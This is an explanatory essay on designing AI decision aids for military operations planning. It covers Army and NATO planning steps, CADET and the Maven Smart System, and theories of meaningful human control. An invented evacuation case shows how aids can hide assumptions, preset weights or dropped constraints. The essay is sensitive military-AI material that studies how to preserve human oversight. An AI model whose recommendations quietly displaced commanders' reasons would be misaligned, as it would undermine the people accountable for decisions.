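# Designing AI decision aids for military operations planning so that human planners stay in control

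## How military operations are planned and what AI aids do

Military operations planning turns a mission into an order that units can carry out. The commander is responsible for the result, but the staff, meaning the officers and soldiers who run the commander's headquarters, do most of the work. They study the situation, develop options and write the order. Armies have experimented for decades with software that takes over parts of this work, and the newest of it uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such software is a *decision aid*, which analyses, predicts or recommends but formally leaves the decision to a person. How much that person really decides depends on where in the planning the software is used.

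### The seven steps

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides the military decision-making process (MDMP) into seven steps. In the first, *receipt of mission*, the headquarters alerts its planners, collects maps, orders and standing procedures, and works out how much time it has. As a rule, the planners may use one third of that time, because subordinate units need the rest to make their own plans. The commander gives initial guidance, and the staff sends a warning order so that those units can start to prepare.

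During *mission analysis*, the staff reads the higher headquarters' order to identify stated and implied tasks. It checks which forces are available, lists constraints such as rules of engagement, and separates facts from assumptions. Meanwhile, the intelligence section studies terrain, weather, civilians and what the enemy might do, which is called intelligence preparation of the battlefield. The staff then briefs the commander on these findings. At the briefing, the commander approves the mission statement, issues the *commander's intent* (a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which every plan must serve) and approves the criteria the staff will later use to compare its options.

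A *course of action* is one complete way of carrying out the mission. During *course of action development*, the planners compare friendly and enemy strength, generate ideas, place forces on the map and write up each option as a sketch with a brief statement. In *course of action analysis*, which soldiers mostly call wargaming, the staff then plays each option through as a series of actions, enemy reactions and counteractions. An intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and has to try, within reason, to win. The logistics section works out whether there will be enough supplies and transport, the civil affairs officer assesses how the operation would affect civilians, and the legal adviser checks whether it complies with the law of war.

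In *course of action comparison*, the staff compares the options against the approved criteria, usually in a table of scores, and makes a recommendation. At *course of action approval*, the commander picks one, changes one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to develop new ones. In the last step, *orders production, dissemination and transition*, the staff turns the chosen option into a full order with annexes and checks it for contradictions before the commander approves it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides the same work into its own seven activities, from planning initiation to development of the operation plan.

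The chief of staff or executive officer runs the timetable and, if the staff cannot agree, decides which option to recommend. The operations officer is responsible for the scheme of manoeuvre and is the only staff officer who can task subordinate units. Only the commander can set the intent and the criteria, decide which information is critical to command decisions, choose a course of action and decide how much risk to accept. However, a risk that might wreck the higher commander's mission needs the higher commander's approval.

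*Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook of lessons from deployments and training centres, reports that units with little planning time often leave out steps of this process. When time is very short, a commander may order the staff to develop a single course of action, wargame it mentally and hand it back for refinement. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduces a later handbook whose stated purpose is to reverse bad trends in how staffs plan during exercises. Evaluators should compare a decision aid with this hurried, partial planning as well as with the full seven steps.

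### What an aid can do at each step

The table lists the kinds of work that designers have built or proposed software for, alongside the matters that doctrine reserves for the commander.

| Step | Work an aid can take on | What the commander decides |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Find and summarise orders, maps and procedures | How to divide the time; first guidance |
| Mission analysis | Extract tasks and constraints; analyse terrain; predict enemy options | Mission statement, intent, critical information, criteria |
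| Course of action development | Generate options; adjust them on request | Which kinds of option to pursue |
| Course of action analysis | Fill in detailed tasks; simulate the fight; estimate losses and supplies | Which enemy actions to plan against |
| Course of action comparison | Score, rank and explain the options | How much each criterion counts |
| Course of action approval | Prepare the decision briefing | The choice, and the risk accepted |
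| Orders production | Draft the order and annexes; look for contradictions | Approval of the order |

AI aids differ in how easily a planner can check their output. A planner can compare a summary of an order with the order itself. A forecast of enemy behaviour has no such original, and neither does a simulated battle, whose result depends on assumptions about how units fight. NATO is cautious even about wargames run by people. Under its doctrine, the results are data points that highlight risk and opportunity, but they neither validate nor invalidate a course of action. A computer simulation deserves at least the same caution, even when it gives its result as a precise percentage.

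### From rule-based planners to language models

Early aids were rule-based. The software applied doctrine and expert knowledge that its makers had written as explicit rules, so its output was fairly easy to explain. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the more ambitious examples, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) from the early 2000s.

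CADET fills in the details of a plan during course of action analysis. For a division, a formation of some 12,000 soldiers, three or four staff officers would typically spend two to eight hours doing this by hand. With CADET, a planner enters the commander's sketch and statement as roughly 2 to 20 high-level tasks, together with the units, the passable terrain and an estimate of what the enemy will do. The software breaks each task into smaller ones and assigns them to units. It also picks routes, sets times, estimates losses and fuel use, and adds enemy reactions and friendly responses to them. It has to do all of this together because the parts depend on each other. For example, a longer route delays a unit, and a delay of even a few minutes changes the unit's task if the enemy arrives first. After about 20 seconds, the planner has a schedule of up to 500 actions, and the plan is usually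 ready to brief after 5 to 30 minutes of corrections. In their own evaluation, Kott and colleagues found that a planner with CADET worked much faster than a conventional staff and produced plans of comparable quality.

Some of the choices CADET's designers made affect who is in control. They rejected game theory methods, which would have computed their own strategy, because CADET had to stay within the concept the commander had already formed. They also passed over an existing planner, partly because they doubted that users would be comfortable with countermoves whose logic they could not follow. But they chose to have the software produce a complete plan for the planner to correct afterwards, instead of having the two build it together. Thirty minutes spread over 500 actions is less than four seconds each, so a planner can check a sample of a plan that size, or whatever looks odd, but hardly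 all of it.

A second generation of software learned from data instead of following written rules. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note the usual complaint that a system going straight from raw data to an output is hard to interpret, while military decisions need a justification that someone can state. Language models eased part of this problem because planners can question them and get answers in ordinary language, but those answers may not give the real reason for a recommendation.

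*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the planning tools that developers would like to build. The tools would create, analyse and compare courses of action at the same time, and keep doing so while the operation runs. Planners would talk to the system, sketch on a board, or highlight part of a plan and tell the system to fix it. The paper cites a course-of-action generator by Goecks and Waytowich, which runs on a language model, as evidence that the core is within reach. The next development is the agent, a language model connected to databases, simulations and other tools, which can work through a multi-step job without a person prompting each step. Park and colleagues propose an architecture that would use AI in every phase of planning, starting with a language model that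 reads the higher headquarters' plan. Their architecture is still a design, and they concede that, because of secrecy, there is very little public evidence of how well any complete system of this sort performs.

### NATO's Maven Smart System

The most prominent system in use is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Google was the first contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested (AFCEA, 2026). In 2024 the US Army awarded a five-year contract worth $480 million. By April 2025, American combatant commands around the world already relied heavily on the system to share and analyse planning data, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

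NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, bought a version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). Over the rest of that year, NATO deployed more than 50 applications on the system. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the system automated scripting and the responses of the opposing force. On 22 June 2026 it reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. Allied Command Operations' headquarters announced this on 30 June, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reprinted the announcement on 12 August as *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

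The NCIA confirmed that the system met the command's requirements, and a security board cleared it for NATO's classified network, but neither step measures whether staffs plan better with it or notice when it is wrong. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of the headquarters about to receive it, told Janes (2026) that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Even after June, the rollout to all of the command's subordinate headquarters was still to come.

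Maven is also more a platform than a single aid. It connects command systems across the alliance and can run any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Two planners using Maven may therefore get advice from different models, and the same planner may get advice from a new model after an update.

### Why a human decision does not settle the matter

A planning aid produces text, maps and numbers, and no unit moves until a person gives an order. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human instruction. Both can be described by their *autonomy*, meaning how much a machine does without human instruction or approval. CADET had a lot of autonomy in working out 500 actions but none in deciding whether anyone carried them out. The gap between the two kinds of system can narrow. Park and colleagues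 relay reports that the American version of Maven has used Anthropic's model Claude to help set priorities among potential targets, which is still advice but is very close to the decision to attack.

An AI aid helps determine which facts, options and comparisons a commander sees and chooses among. It can therefore weaken human control even when the commander signs the order.

The U.S. Army cautions planners that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong. Software that condenses forty pages into one can easily turn "we assume the bridge is usable" into "the bridge is usable", and people who rely on the summary won't know there was anything to check.

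AI aids also suggest options. In an example from McDowell and colleagues, a fictional officer, Major Mahomes, comes under attack and gets three alternatives from the software, ranked by expected success. The first two have much higher success rates than the third, so the major examines only those. McDowell and colleagues present this as the technology working well, and perhaps it is. The major makes the final choice, but rules out the third option without examining it, based on a success rate that the major did not calculate and does not question.

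Comparisons are the least visible of all. In an invented example, a brigade staff has to move 4,000 civilians out of a threatened town and has two courses of action. The northern route takes 10,000 gallons of fuel, with 4 casualties expected. The river route takes 9,900 gallons, with 12 casualties expected. One scoring method in the Army's guide gives the best figure on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0, then adds up the points. The northern route scores 0 for fuel and 100 for casualties, and the river route scores the reverse. They tie, even though the river route saves only 100 gallons and is expected to cause eight more casualties. The guide warns of a similarly absurd result in a simpler ranking method, where a gallon of fuel can count as much as a casualty. It advises staffs to show the commander the raw figures, and allows them to weight the criteria. An aid that reports only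 the totals, using weights preset by its manufacturer, hides the raw figures from the commander and keeps the staff from setting the weights.

Human staffs also filter options. Under NATO doctrine, planners should drop any course of action that fails the viability tests and not present it to the commander, so commanders already choose from options that others have selected. An AI aid changes how easily commanders can find out what was left out. A commander can ask an intelligence officer why an option disappeared, and under the Army's guide, staffs should report significant disagreement among themselves. But officers who all start from the same generated analysis may have no disagreement to report. McDowell and colleagues make a related point about their own field. They write that repetition and group discussion in today's planning give people a shared understanding of the plan, and that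 new technology often replaces these. Planners used to learn the plan during some of the hours that CADET saves.

Aids can also let planners consider more options. With good software, a tired staff that would otherwise have time for one course of action might seriously consider four and test each against more than one enemy response. Banning aids would therefore not be a safe default for keeping planners in control, and requiring a human signature on the final plan is not enough either. Much of the debate now uses a stricter standard, *meaningful human control*, which requires that people understand what a system does, can change it, and can fairly be held responsible for it.

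Whether planners reach that standard depends partly on how they treat the advice. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice more than its quality warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the evacuation planner never checks whether the bridge can carry loaded buses because the route map shows no warning there. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having better evidence. For example, the planner accepts the aid's convoy route across the bridge even though engineers have reported the bridge down. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice more than its quality warrants. A staff that caught the bridge error might also reject the aid's traffic estimates, even if those are better than its own.

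Both definitions depend on how good the advice is, so the two failings are hard for an observer to detect. A planner who accepts nearly every recommendation may be biased, or may have a very good aid. Encouraging planners to be more trusting or more suspicious in general will reduce one failing but worsen the other, so a designer has to help them tell good advice from bad in each case.

Designers still have to decide what makes a recommendation good, and for whom. *Value-sensitive design* is a method that identifies the values of everyone affected by a technology and builds those values into it from the start. For an evacuation aid, the people affected include the planners who use it and the 4,000 people on the buses, who will never see it.

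## What human control over a plan requires

Meaningful human control began as a demand about weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, and governments have debated it at the United Nations ever since. Most accept that some such control is necessary. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes the same broad consensus in a study that NATO's research organisation released in January 2026. There is much less agreement on what it consists of.

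Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, returns to the three elements of human control in Article 36's original report. The people who plan and carry out an attack need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. An operator has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and execute the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. Only the positive action is specific to the moment of firing, while the information and accountability requirements also apply during planning, when decision aids are used.

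### An air strike decided before take-off

Merel Ekelhof studied how armed forces choose and attack targets by talking with more than 50 practitioners and taking part in courses and exercises. Her article *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night with satellite-guided bombs.

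The pilot's briefing contains a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and their property, a recommendation on the number and type of weapons, the intended point of impact, and the weather forecast. The expected harm is low if everyone follows the precautions in the plan. The forecast is for cloud and heavy rain, so the pilot will probably never see the compound. The mission then has six steps.

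| Step | What the pilot does | What the pilot relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target | Preprogrammed coordinates |
| Fix | Typically makes no visual check | The aircraft's systems, and the staff's earlier approval of the target |
| Track | Keeps flying, since the compound cannot move | The same coordinates |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the bomb's course, angle and speed | Earlier checks by intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander |
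| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer that works out the best moment, and the bomb's own guidance |
| Assess | Reports whatever is visible | Other people, who collect better evidence later |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or works out whether the attack is lawful. Article 36 would probably deny that this is control, because it does not count pressing a button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". Ekelhof notes that one can also argue the opposite, because the pilot releases the bomb expecting a particular effect on a known target. An article on Just Security states more firmly that, in air combat, a pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range has meaningful human control, even with only seconds to decide.

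Ekelhof suggests that the argument about the pilot may focus on the wrong person. People at headquarters set the objectives, developed and approved the target, estimated the harm and imposed the restrictions, and they did some of this before anyone had considered which weapon to use. She concludes that control is distributed across the organisation, and that the useful question is whether the organisation as a whole can ensure it. In a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she adds that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

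Planning settles the most when the target is a fixed building attacked on a prearranged schedule. When targets turn up during a mission, the pilot may get a much thinner briefing and may not know what type of target it is. Ekelhof's main point still holds in those cases, but it raises a problem for planning staffs, because software can now draft most of what was in the fixed-target briefing. If the target description, the harm estimate and the weapons recommendation all come from a model, and the staff merely passes them on, then headquarters lacks control just as the pilot does.

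### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for control, which can be used to test whether an organisation has it. They are based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led them to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone on a potent drug may be unable to respond to reasons, while a brainwashed person may respond to reasons well, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process by which people decide, and apply both requirements to that whole process.

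*Tracking* adapts the requirement about reasons. A decision-making system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many models or devices separate a person from the final effects. It must also respond to the relevant facts. For this part they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be a fact that matters to the plan, such as "the bridge can carry loaded buses". An aid tracks P if two things hold:

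- If P were false, the aid would not report P.
- If P were true, the aid would report P.

Human control over a plan requires an aid whose reports track the conditions they describe, because a report can be correct by chance. Suppose the evacuation aid reports a usable bridge because its map shows a road crossing the river there. The bridge is sound, so the report is correct, but the aid would give the same report if the bridge had collapsed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

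The same kind of test can show whether the aid responds to the commander's reasons. Suppose the commander decides that keeping hospital patients with their carers matters more than finishing by dawn. The aid's ranking of the convoy plans should then change wherever that reason favours a different plan. If no change of priorities ever affects the ranking, the aid is not tracking the commander's reasons, even if the commander likes its answer. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that this is far from control theory in engineering, which looks mainly at the causal link between a controller and a machine. Software that works with probabilities can still pass the test, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

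The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human, but they might be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's, and they need not be good. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war has meaningful human control over it, and is guilty because of that control. A staff could therefore have full control of an evacuation plan that treats the evacuees badly.

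*Tracing* adapts the requirement that the process be the person's own. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately judge them for those effects, given their role. Their responsibility can come from an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when an accident happens, but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving.

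Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which everyone means well but tracing still fails, because nobody both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for its use. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the machine, because they have too little training or experience with it.

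This is also their answer to Mark Roorda, a scholar who argued that NATO's targeting procedures, properly followed, would keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control. They agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance, and that rules and roles are part of control. But a procedure that requires commanders to assess a machine does not make them able to do it. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. A brigade commander with a planning aid has fewer questions to answer, but may be no better equipped to answer them.

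According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, people who rely on a system have a duty to check whether it lets them do what they ought to do. Its designers therefore have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. For a planning aid, this would rule out a casualty estimate whose assumptions the staff cannot see.

### Umbrello's case for more autonomy

In *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, Umbrello proposes a modified value-sensitive design as the practical way to build such control into weapons. His theory combines Ekelhof's account with tracking and tracing. People exercise control at the *operational level* when they plan and command, and at the *design level* when they make the system. The two levels depend on each other because planners supply the objectives and legal limits that a machine must respond to, and designers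 determine whether it does. Umbrello therefore wants operations planners to sit on design teams.

He also draws a conclusion that many opponents of autonomous weapons would reject. A machine can have more autonomy without people having less control, and in some cases people gain control. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody in a military operation acts with full autonomy. Soldiers, pilots and machines all work within a plan, made by people, that limits where they go, what they attack and how much harm is acceptable.
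2. The control that grounds responsibility consists of tracking and tracing. Having a person at the controls does not guarantee it, and it can exist without one.
3. Designers can build a machine that responds to the planners' reasons, and whose abilities and effects the relevant people understand.
4. For some tasks, such a machine would follow the planners' reasons at least as well as a person with little information, like the F-16 pilot above the clouds.
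5. Giving the machine those tasks therefore need not reduce human control of the operation, and may increase it.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Umbrello treats it as a condition that designers have to meet, and presents no trial of a weapon that meets it. On Umbrello's account, a commander who can watch an autonomous weapon and switch it off, but cannot understand why it acts as it does, lacks meaningful human control, although the weapon's designers may have it. Schraagen (2024) similarly argues that human control over military systems is possible because their autonomy is bounded.

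Umbrello admits that the argument is weaker in fast-changing engagements, especially for machines on the ground. A ground robot meets situations that its planners did not foresee, even inside the area they assigned to it. Control at the operational level may then be insufficient, and he proposes to compensate through design. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give this problem more weight. Their example is Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. In that time, the enemy may move a radar next to a school, and the planners' approval would then rest on outdated facts.

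### When the machine helps to make the plan

For a planning aid, the difficulty comes earlier, in step 1. The plan people make is supposed to limit what the machine does, but the machine may have helped write that plan.

Suppose the aid reads the order from the division and lists its constraints for the brigade staff, but misses an instruction to keep the hospital road clear for ambulances. It then generates three ways to evacuate the town, two of which use the hospital road, and checks them against its own list. All three pass, so the staff sees three options marked valid, and the commander picks one that uses the road. On paper, the operational level has worked as it should, but the division's instruction had no effect on the plan.

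Several human limits still apply. The higher commander has set the mission, and the law and the rules of engagement apply whether or not they appear in the software's output. Doctrine reserves the intent and the criteria for the commander. The officer who has to drive the convoy may know about the ambulances and object. But these limits only help if they reach the plan without passing through the aid. Someone on the staff has to read the division's order itself, and the commander has to form the intent and the criteria personally, preferably before seeing the generated options. Step 1 must therefore be stricter for planning, requiring people to bound the machine with decisions they did not take from it.

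The design level can take on more of the responsibility for human control, but only up to a point. Designers can help by making an aid link every constraint to the sentence it came from, but they cannot know in advance what a particular brigade commander will care about in a particular town. The problem is harder still when the aid is a general-purpose model on a platform like Maven, where one model may replace another.

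Planning has one advantage over Umbrello's hard cases: a staff usually has hours to decide, while a weapon's operator may have seconds, and a bad draft hurts nobody until someone turns it into an order. That advantage shrinks if the aid keeps revising the plan during the operation, as McDowell and colleagues envisage. A staff that approves a new convoy route every ten minutes is working in conditions close to the fast-changing engagement for which Umbrello makes his exception.

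A weaker form of the claim that autonomy can increase control also holds, because an aid can give a tired staff time to consider more options. If the bus timings change with the facts and the routes change with the commander's reasons, the commander shapes more of the final plan than before. But this only happens if the staff spends the hours it saves on examining the routes, and an impatient headquarters can just as easily use them to issue the order sooner.

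### Control spread over many hands

Ekelhof and Umbrello both accept that many people share control. A critic can reply that, if enough people share it, nobody may have enough.

Trabucco's article opens with an invented case. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests its operators' approval for a strike, but attacks with one second left, while they are still deliberating, and six noncombatants die. She argues that the public would ask only about the operator and forget both the developers and the campaign planner who authorised such strikes in remote areas. Considering all of them reveals more opportunities for control. However, Trabucco explicitly does not claim that control at the separate stages adds up to meaningful human control.

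In a planning staff, the engineer officer might assume that the aid has the latest report on the bridge, while the planner assumes that the engineer officer has checked the route. The chief of staff sees that two sections have cleared it, and the commander sees that the staff agrees. Nobody has asked whether the bridge is standing, although each person has behaved fairly reasonably.

An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defends a wide view of human control as the set of structures that people create to manage war, including processes and doctrine. On this view, a weapon that does not fit those structures is impermissible. This is a fair description of how armies work, and it explains why an individual does not need to know everything. But structure alone does not ensure control, because everyone on the evacuation staff followed the process and the staff still did not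 control the plan.

Tracing gives a better answer because it requires the same person to have both the understanding and the responsibility. The bridge case fails that test, as it should. For planning, though, "at least one person" is a weak requirement. An engineer at the manufacturer might understand the route software thoroughly and feel responsible for it without ever having heard of the town. The system as a whole might then pass even though nobody in the headquarters knew what the route depended on.

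Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work towards. First, the morally loaded situations in which the system ought to operate should be explicitly defined, and the system should stay within them. For the evacuation, these might include calculating bus loads but exclude deciding who leaves last. Second, people and software should have compatible representations, so that the planner and the route model use the same definition of "usable road". Third, a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the software's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

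Proportion is the most useful of these against the objection, because it means a headquarters cannot close the gap by naming someone. An engineer officer who is to answer for the bridge needs to see how old the bridge report is and have the authority to stop the route. The same applies to the commander, who is formally responsible for everything but cannot check everything. Legal rules and records may later establish who answers for what, but they cannot make up for understanding that was missing when the staff made its choice.

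A staff can divide the work of planning among any number of people, but for each important judgement in the plan, one person must both understand it and be responsible for it. That person should be in the headquarters or reachable from it.

### Six conditions for the individual planner

In a paper for NATO, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher name six conditions a person needs to have control: freedom of choice, influence over the system, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A busy staff can lose any of these without noticing.

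Planners have no real *choice* when their options differ only on the surface. For example, three evacuation routes that cross the same bridge all fail if that bridge is lost. Planners also have less choice when it is hard to say no, for instance because the briefing is in twenty minutes and nobody has prepared an alternative. Adding options does not always help, since Chiou and Lee warn in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that many options can overwhelm people.

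*Influence* requires that planners be able to change a plan as well as accept or reject it. A planner may be able to accept or reject a convoy schedule but have no way to tell the software that the hospital needs two more hours. Even if the planner can enter that correction, the software may drop it without notice when it recalculates. Influence can also come too late. Once subordinate units have started to prepare from an early draft, the staff may be reluctant to change it, even if the software still allows changes.

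*Time* is the condition for human control that decision aids should improve, but they do so only if planners can use the time saved to think. A headquarters that comes to expect drafts as fast as CADET's may schedule the briefing earlier, which leaves the staff with a finished plan but less time than before to find its flaws.

*Understanding of the situation* can fade even when the aid performs well. A planner who receives a route from software may know only that it is marked green, and not that the market square is too narrow for buses, which they would have learned by measuring the roads and arguing about the crossing points. They can still present the plan confidently, so the loss may go unnoticed until something changes and the staff has to improvise.

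*Understanding of the system* means knowing what it does with its inputs and where it is weak. The evacuation planners may operate the aid fluently without knowing that its traffic model assumes civilians will stay off the roads until someone calls them to the buses. An update can also make last year's training wrong, leaving staff confident in an outdated understanding of the aid, which may be worse than having no understanding of it.

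A planner can understand the system without having the *ability to predict* it. For example, a planner may know that a language model can leave things out but not which of forty pages it will skip. Prediction also has to cover the system's surroundings. The aid's schedule may be perfectly consistent, but once it is public, thousands of people may load their own cars and fill the road, and someone has to foresee this to control the plan.

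The conditions also affect one another. Planners need time to understand a plan, and extra information takes up that time. Explaining every bus movement would improve understanding in theory, but planners would have no time to read the explanations. Chiou and Lee caution that better information alone will not secure control in complex tasks, because uncertainty remains and some decisions are hard even for well-informed people.

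Boardman and Butcher's conditions apply to a person, while tracking applies to the whole system of people and software. A planner might have choice, time and understanding but still work with an aid that ignores half of the commander's reasons. A workable standard for a plan therefore needs both the conditions and tracking. For every judgement that could seriously affect the mission or the people in its path, someone in the headquarters should meet the six conditions and know that the judgement is theirs. The aid's output should also change when the facts or the reasons of the people in charge change.

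### How much control, and for what

Applying that standard to every bus departure would bring the staff's work to a halt. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single form of human control suits every weapon. Human control always has to serve three functions. A person must be able to prevent harm when the machine fails, it must be possible to hold someone legally responsible fairly, and humans must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. How much control this requires depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

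One scale of human control over weapons, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, has five levels. At level 1, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2, a program suggests targets and a person chooses. At level 3, the program selects a target and a person approves it. At level 4, the program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it. At level 5, no person is involved after activation. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, but states could agree on exceptions as if-then rules. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects in a well-structured setting, then level 4 is enough. The strict default makes it harder for exceptions to multiply through neglect.

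On this scale, nearly every planning aid looks safe. An aid that offers several courses of action is at level 2, and one that offers a finished plan for approval is at level 3. But level 2 also covers the case of McDowell and colleagues' Major Mahomes, who never examined the third option because of the software's ranking. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize the general problem and call for understandable systems and better training to improve the quality of human involvement. For planning, their if-then method is more useful than their scale. A staff could decide that if a calculation uses verified data and an error would show up before the buses leave, then a spot check is enough. It could also decide that if a recommendation determines who bears more danger, then a person has to work through the alternatives.

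Any rule about human control depends on what the control is supposed to achieve. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that people can control military AI in various ways, and that useful policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. In earlier work, Davidovic distinguished five purposes for requiring control: safety and precision, responsibility, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions.

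In the evacuation, each of these purposes calls for involving different people. For safety, whoever is most likely to catch the bridge error should check the plan, and if tests showed that a second program catches it more often, the program should do the checking. Responsibility requires someone with enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about the plan. Dignity may require a human being to decide whom to expose to danger, even if software would choose just as well. Consent has to come from the townspeople rather than the headquarters, and they would need to know enough to object. Institutional stability might require only the appearance of control, so a commander's signature on an unread plan could serve it quite well while doing nothing for the other four purposes.

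*The many meanings of meaningful human control*, by the philosopher Scott Robbins, adds that people who call for control should also specify what a person should control, such as the training data, the inputs or the outputs. A planning staff normally controls some of the inputs and can edit the output. It rarely has any say over the training data, so it has to take any demands about that data to whoever buys or builds the aid.

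In *Who is controlling whom?* (2023), Christen and colleagues present AI that controls humans as an alternative to human control of AI. They consider security work, including armed conflict and disaster relief, in which people decide under stress with little time and information. A mild version in planning would be software that blocks the release of a convoy order while an engineer's report lists a bridge on the route as destroyed. This should be welcome on safety grounds if it works, but anyone concerned with responsibility will also want to know who can override the block and whether that person would understand why it was there. Christen and colleagues hold that moral responsibility for decisions about human life should remain with humans.

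Tracking itself poses a further difficulty. Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* uses work on value and rational choice to identify a critical gap in how the theory handles reasons. In a plan, the commander's reasons may not settle which option to choose. If the buses leave at night, enemy observers are less likely to see them. If they leave at dawn, the journey is safer for the hospital patients. The commander cares about both, but the commander's intent doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. An aid that has to produce a ranking will apply its preset weights anyway. Its output could therefore respond to every reason the commander gave, even though the commander never decided when the buses should leave.

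## Mapping the decisions, data and people around the aid

The first practical task in designing an aid is to describe the whole system around it, including the people, the data and the choices that come before the software produces anything, because some of those choices are easy to miss. For example, the preset weights that determine when the buses leave may have been chosen by a programmer who needed the software to run and typed in a reasonable number. The brigade staff would not list that choice among the decisions in its plan, so nobody there would think to question it.

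In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe a gate guard who, like Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, acts within choices that others have made. The guard orders remotely activated guns to fire at suspected car bombs, but the armed forces and the base commander have already accepted that bystanders may be in the zone. A planning staff likewise depends on the choices of whoever configured its aid, and often doesn't know what those choices were.

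### Listing the decisions

In the evacuation example, enemy forces may reach the town in 36 hours. The brigade has 40 buses with 50 seats each, so moving 4,000 people takes two trips. The northern route and the river route leave town over the same bridge and separate on the far bank. A third road runs through the hills and avoids the river, but takes five hours each way. The aid ranks the routes using a map, a traffic model and the engineers' survey of the bridge.

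An inventory of decisions covers those made from receipt of mission to release of the order. It must also include the choices that people at the design level make when the aid is bought and set up. For each decision, the mapper records who makes it, what it is based on, how long it can be reversed, whom it can harm and which later choices it rules out.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it rests on | Reversible until | Whom it can harm | What it closes off |
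|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bridge data to load | Database administrator | The latest survey on file | Any time, if someone notices | Passengers and drivers | Use of newer reports |
| Drop routes longer than four hours | Manufacturer, by default | A guess about typical missions | The commander's choice | People who would be safer on the hill road | The only route without the bridge |
| How much fuel, time and casualties count | Manufacturer, unless the staff changes it | The same guess | The commander's choice | Passengers | Close study of low-ranked routes |
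| When the enemy will arrive | Intelligence section, with the aid | Reports and enemy doctrine | The departure time | Residents and soldiers | Slower options |
| Which route to take | Commander | The staff's comparison | Departure, at a growing cost | Everyone in the convoy | Preparation of other roads |
| Where and when residents board | Commander, advised by civil affairs | The bus schedule | The announcement | Residents, above all those who cannot walk far | A quiet departure |

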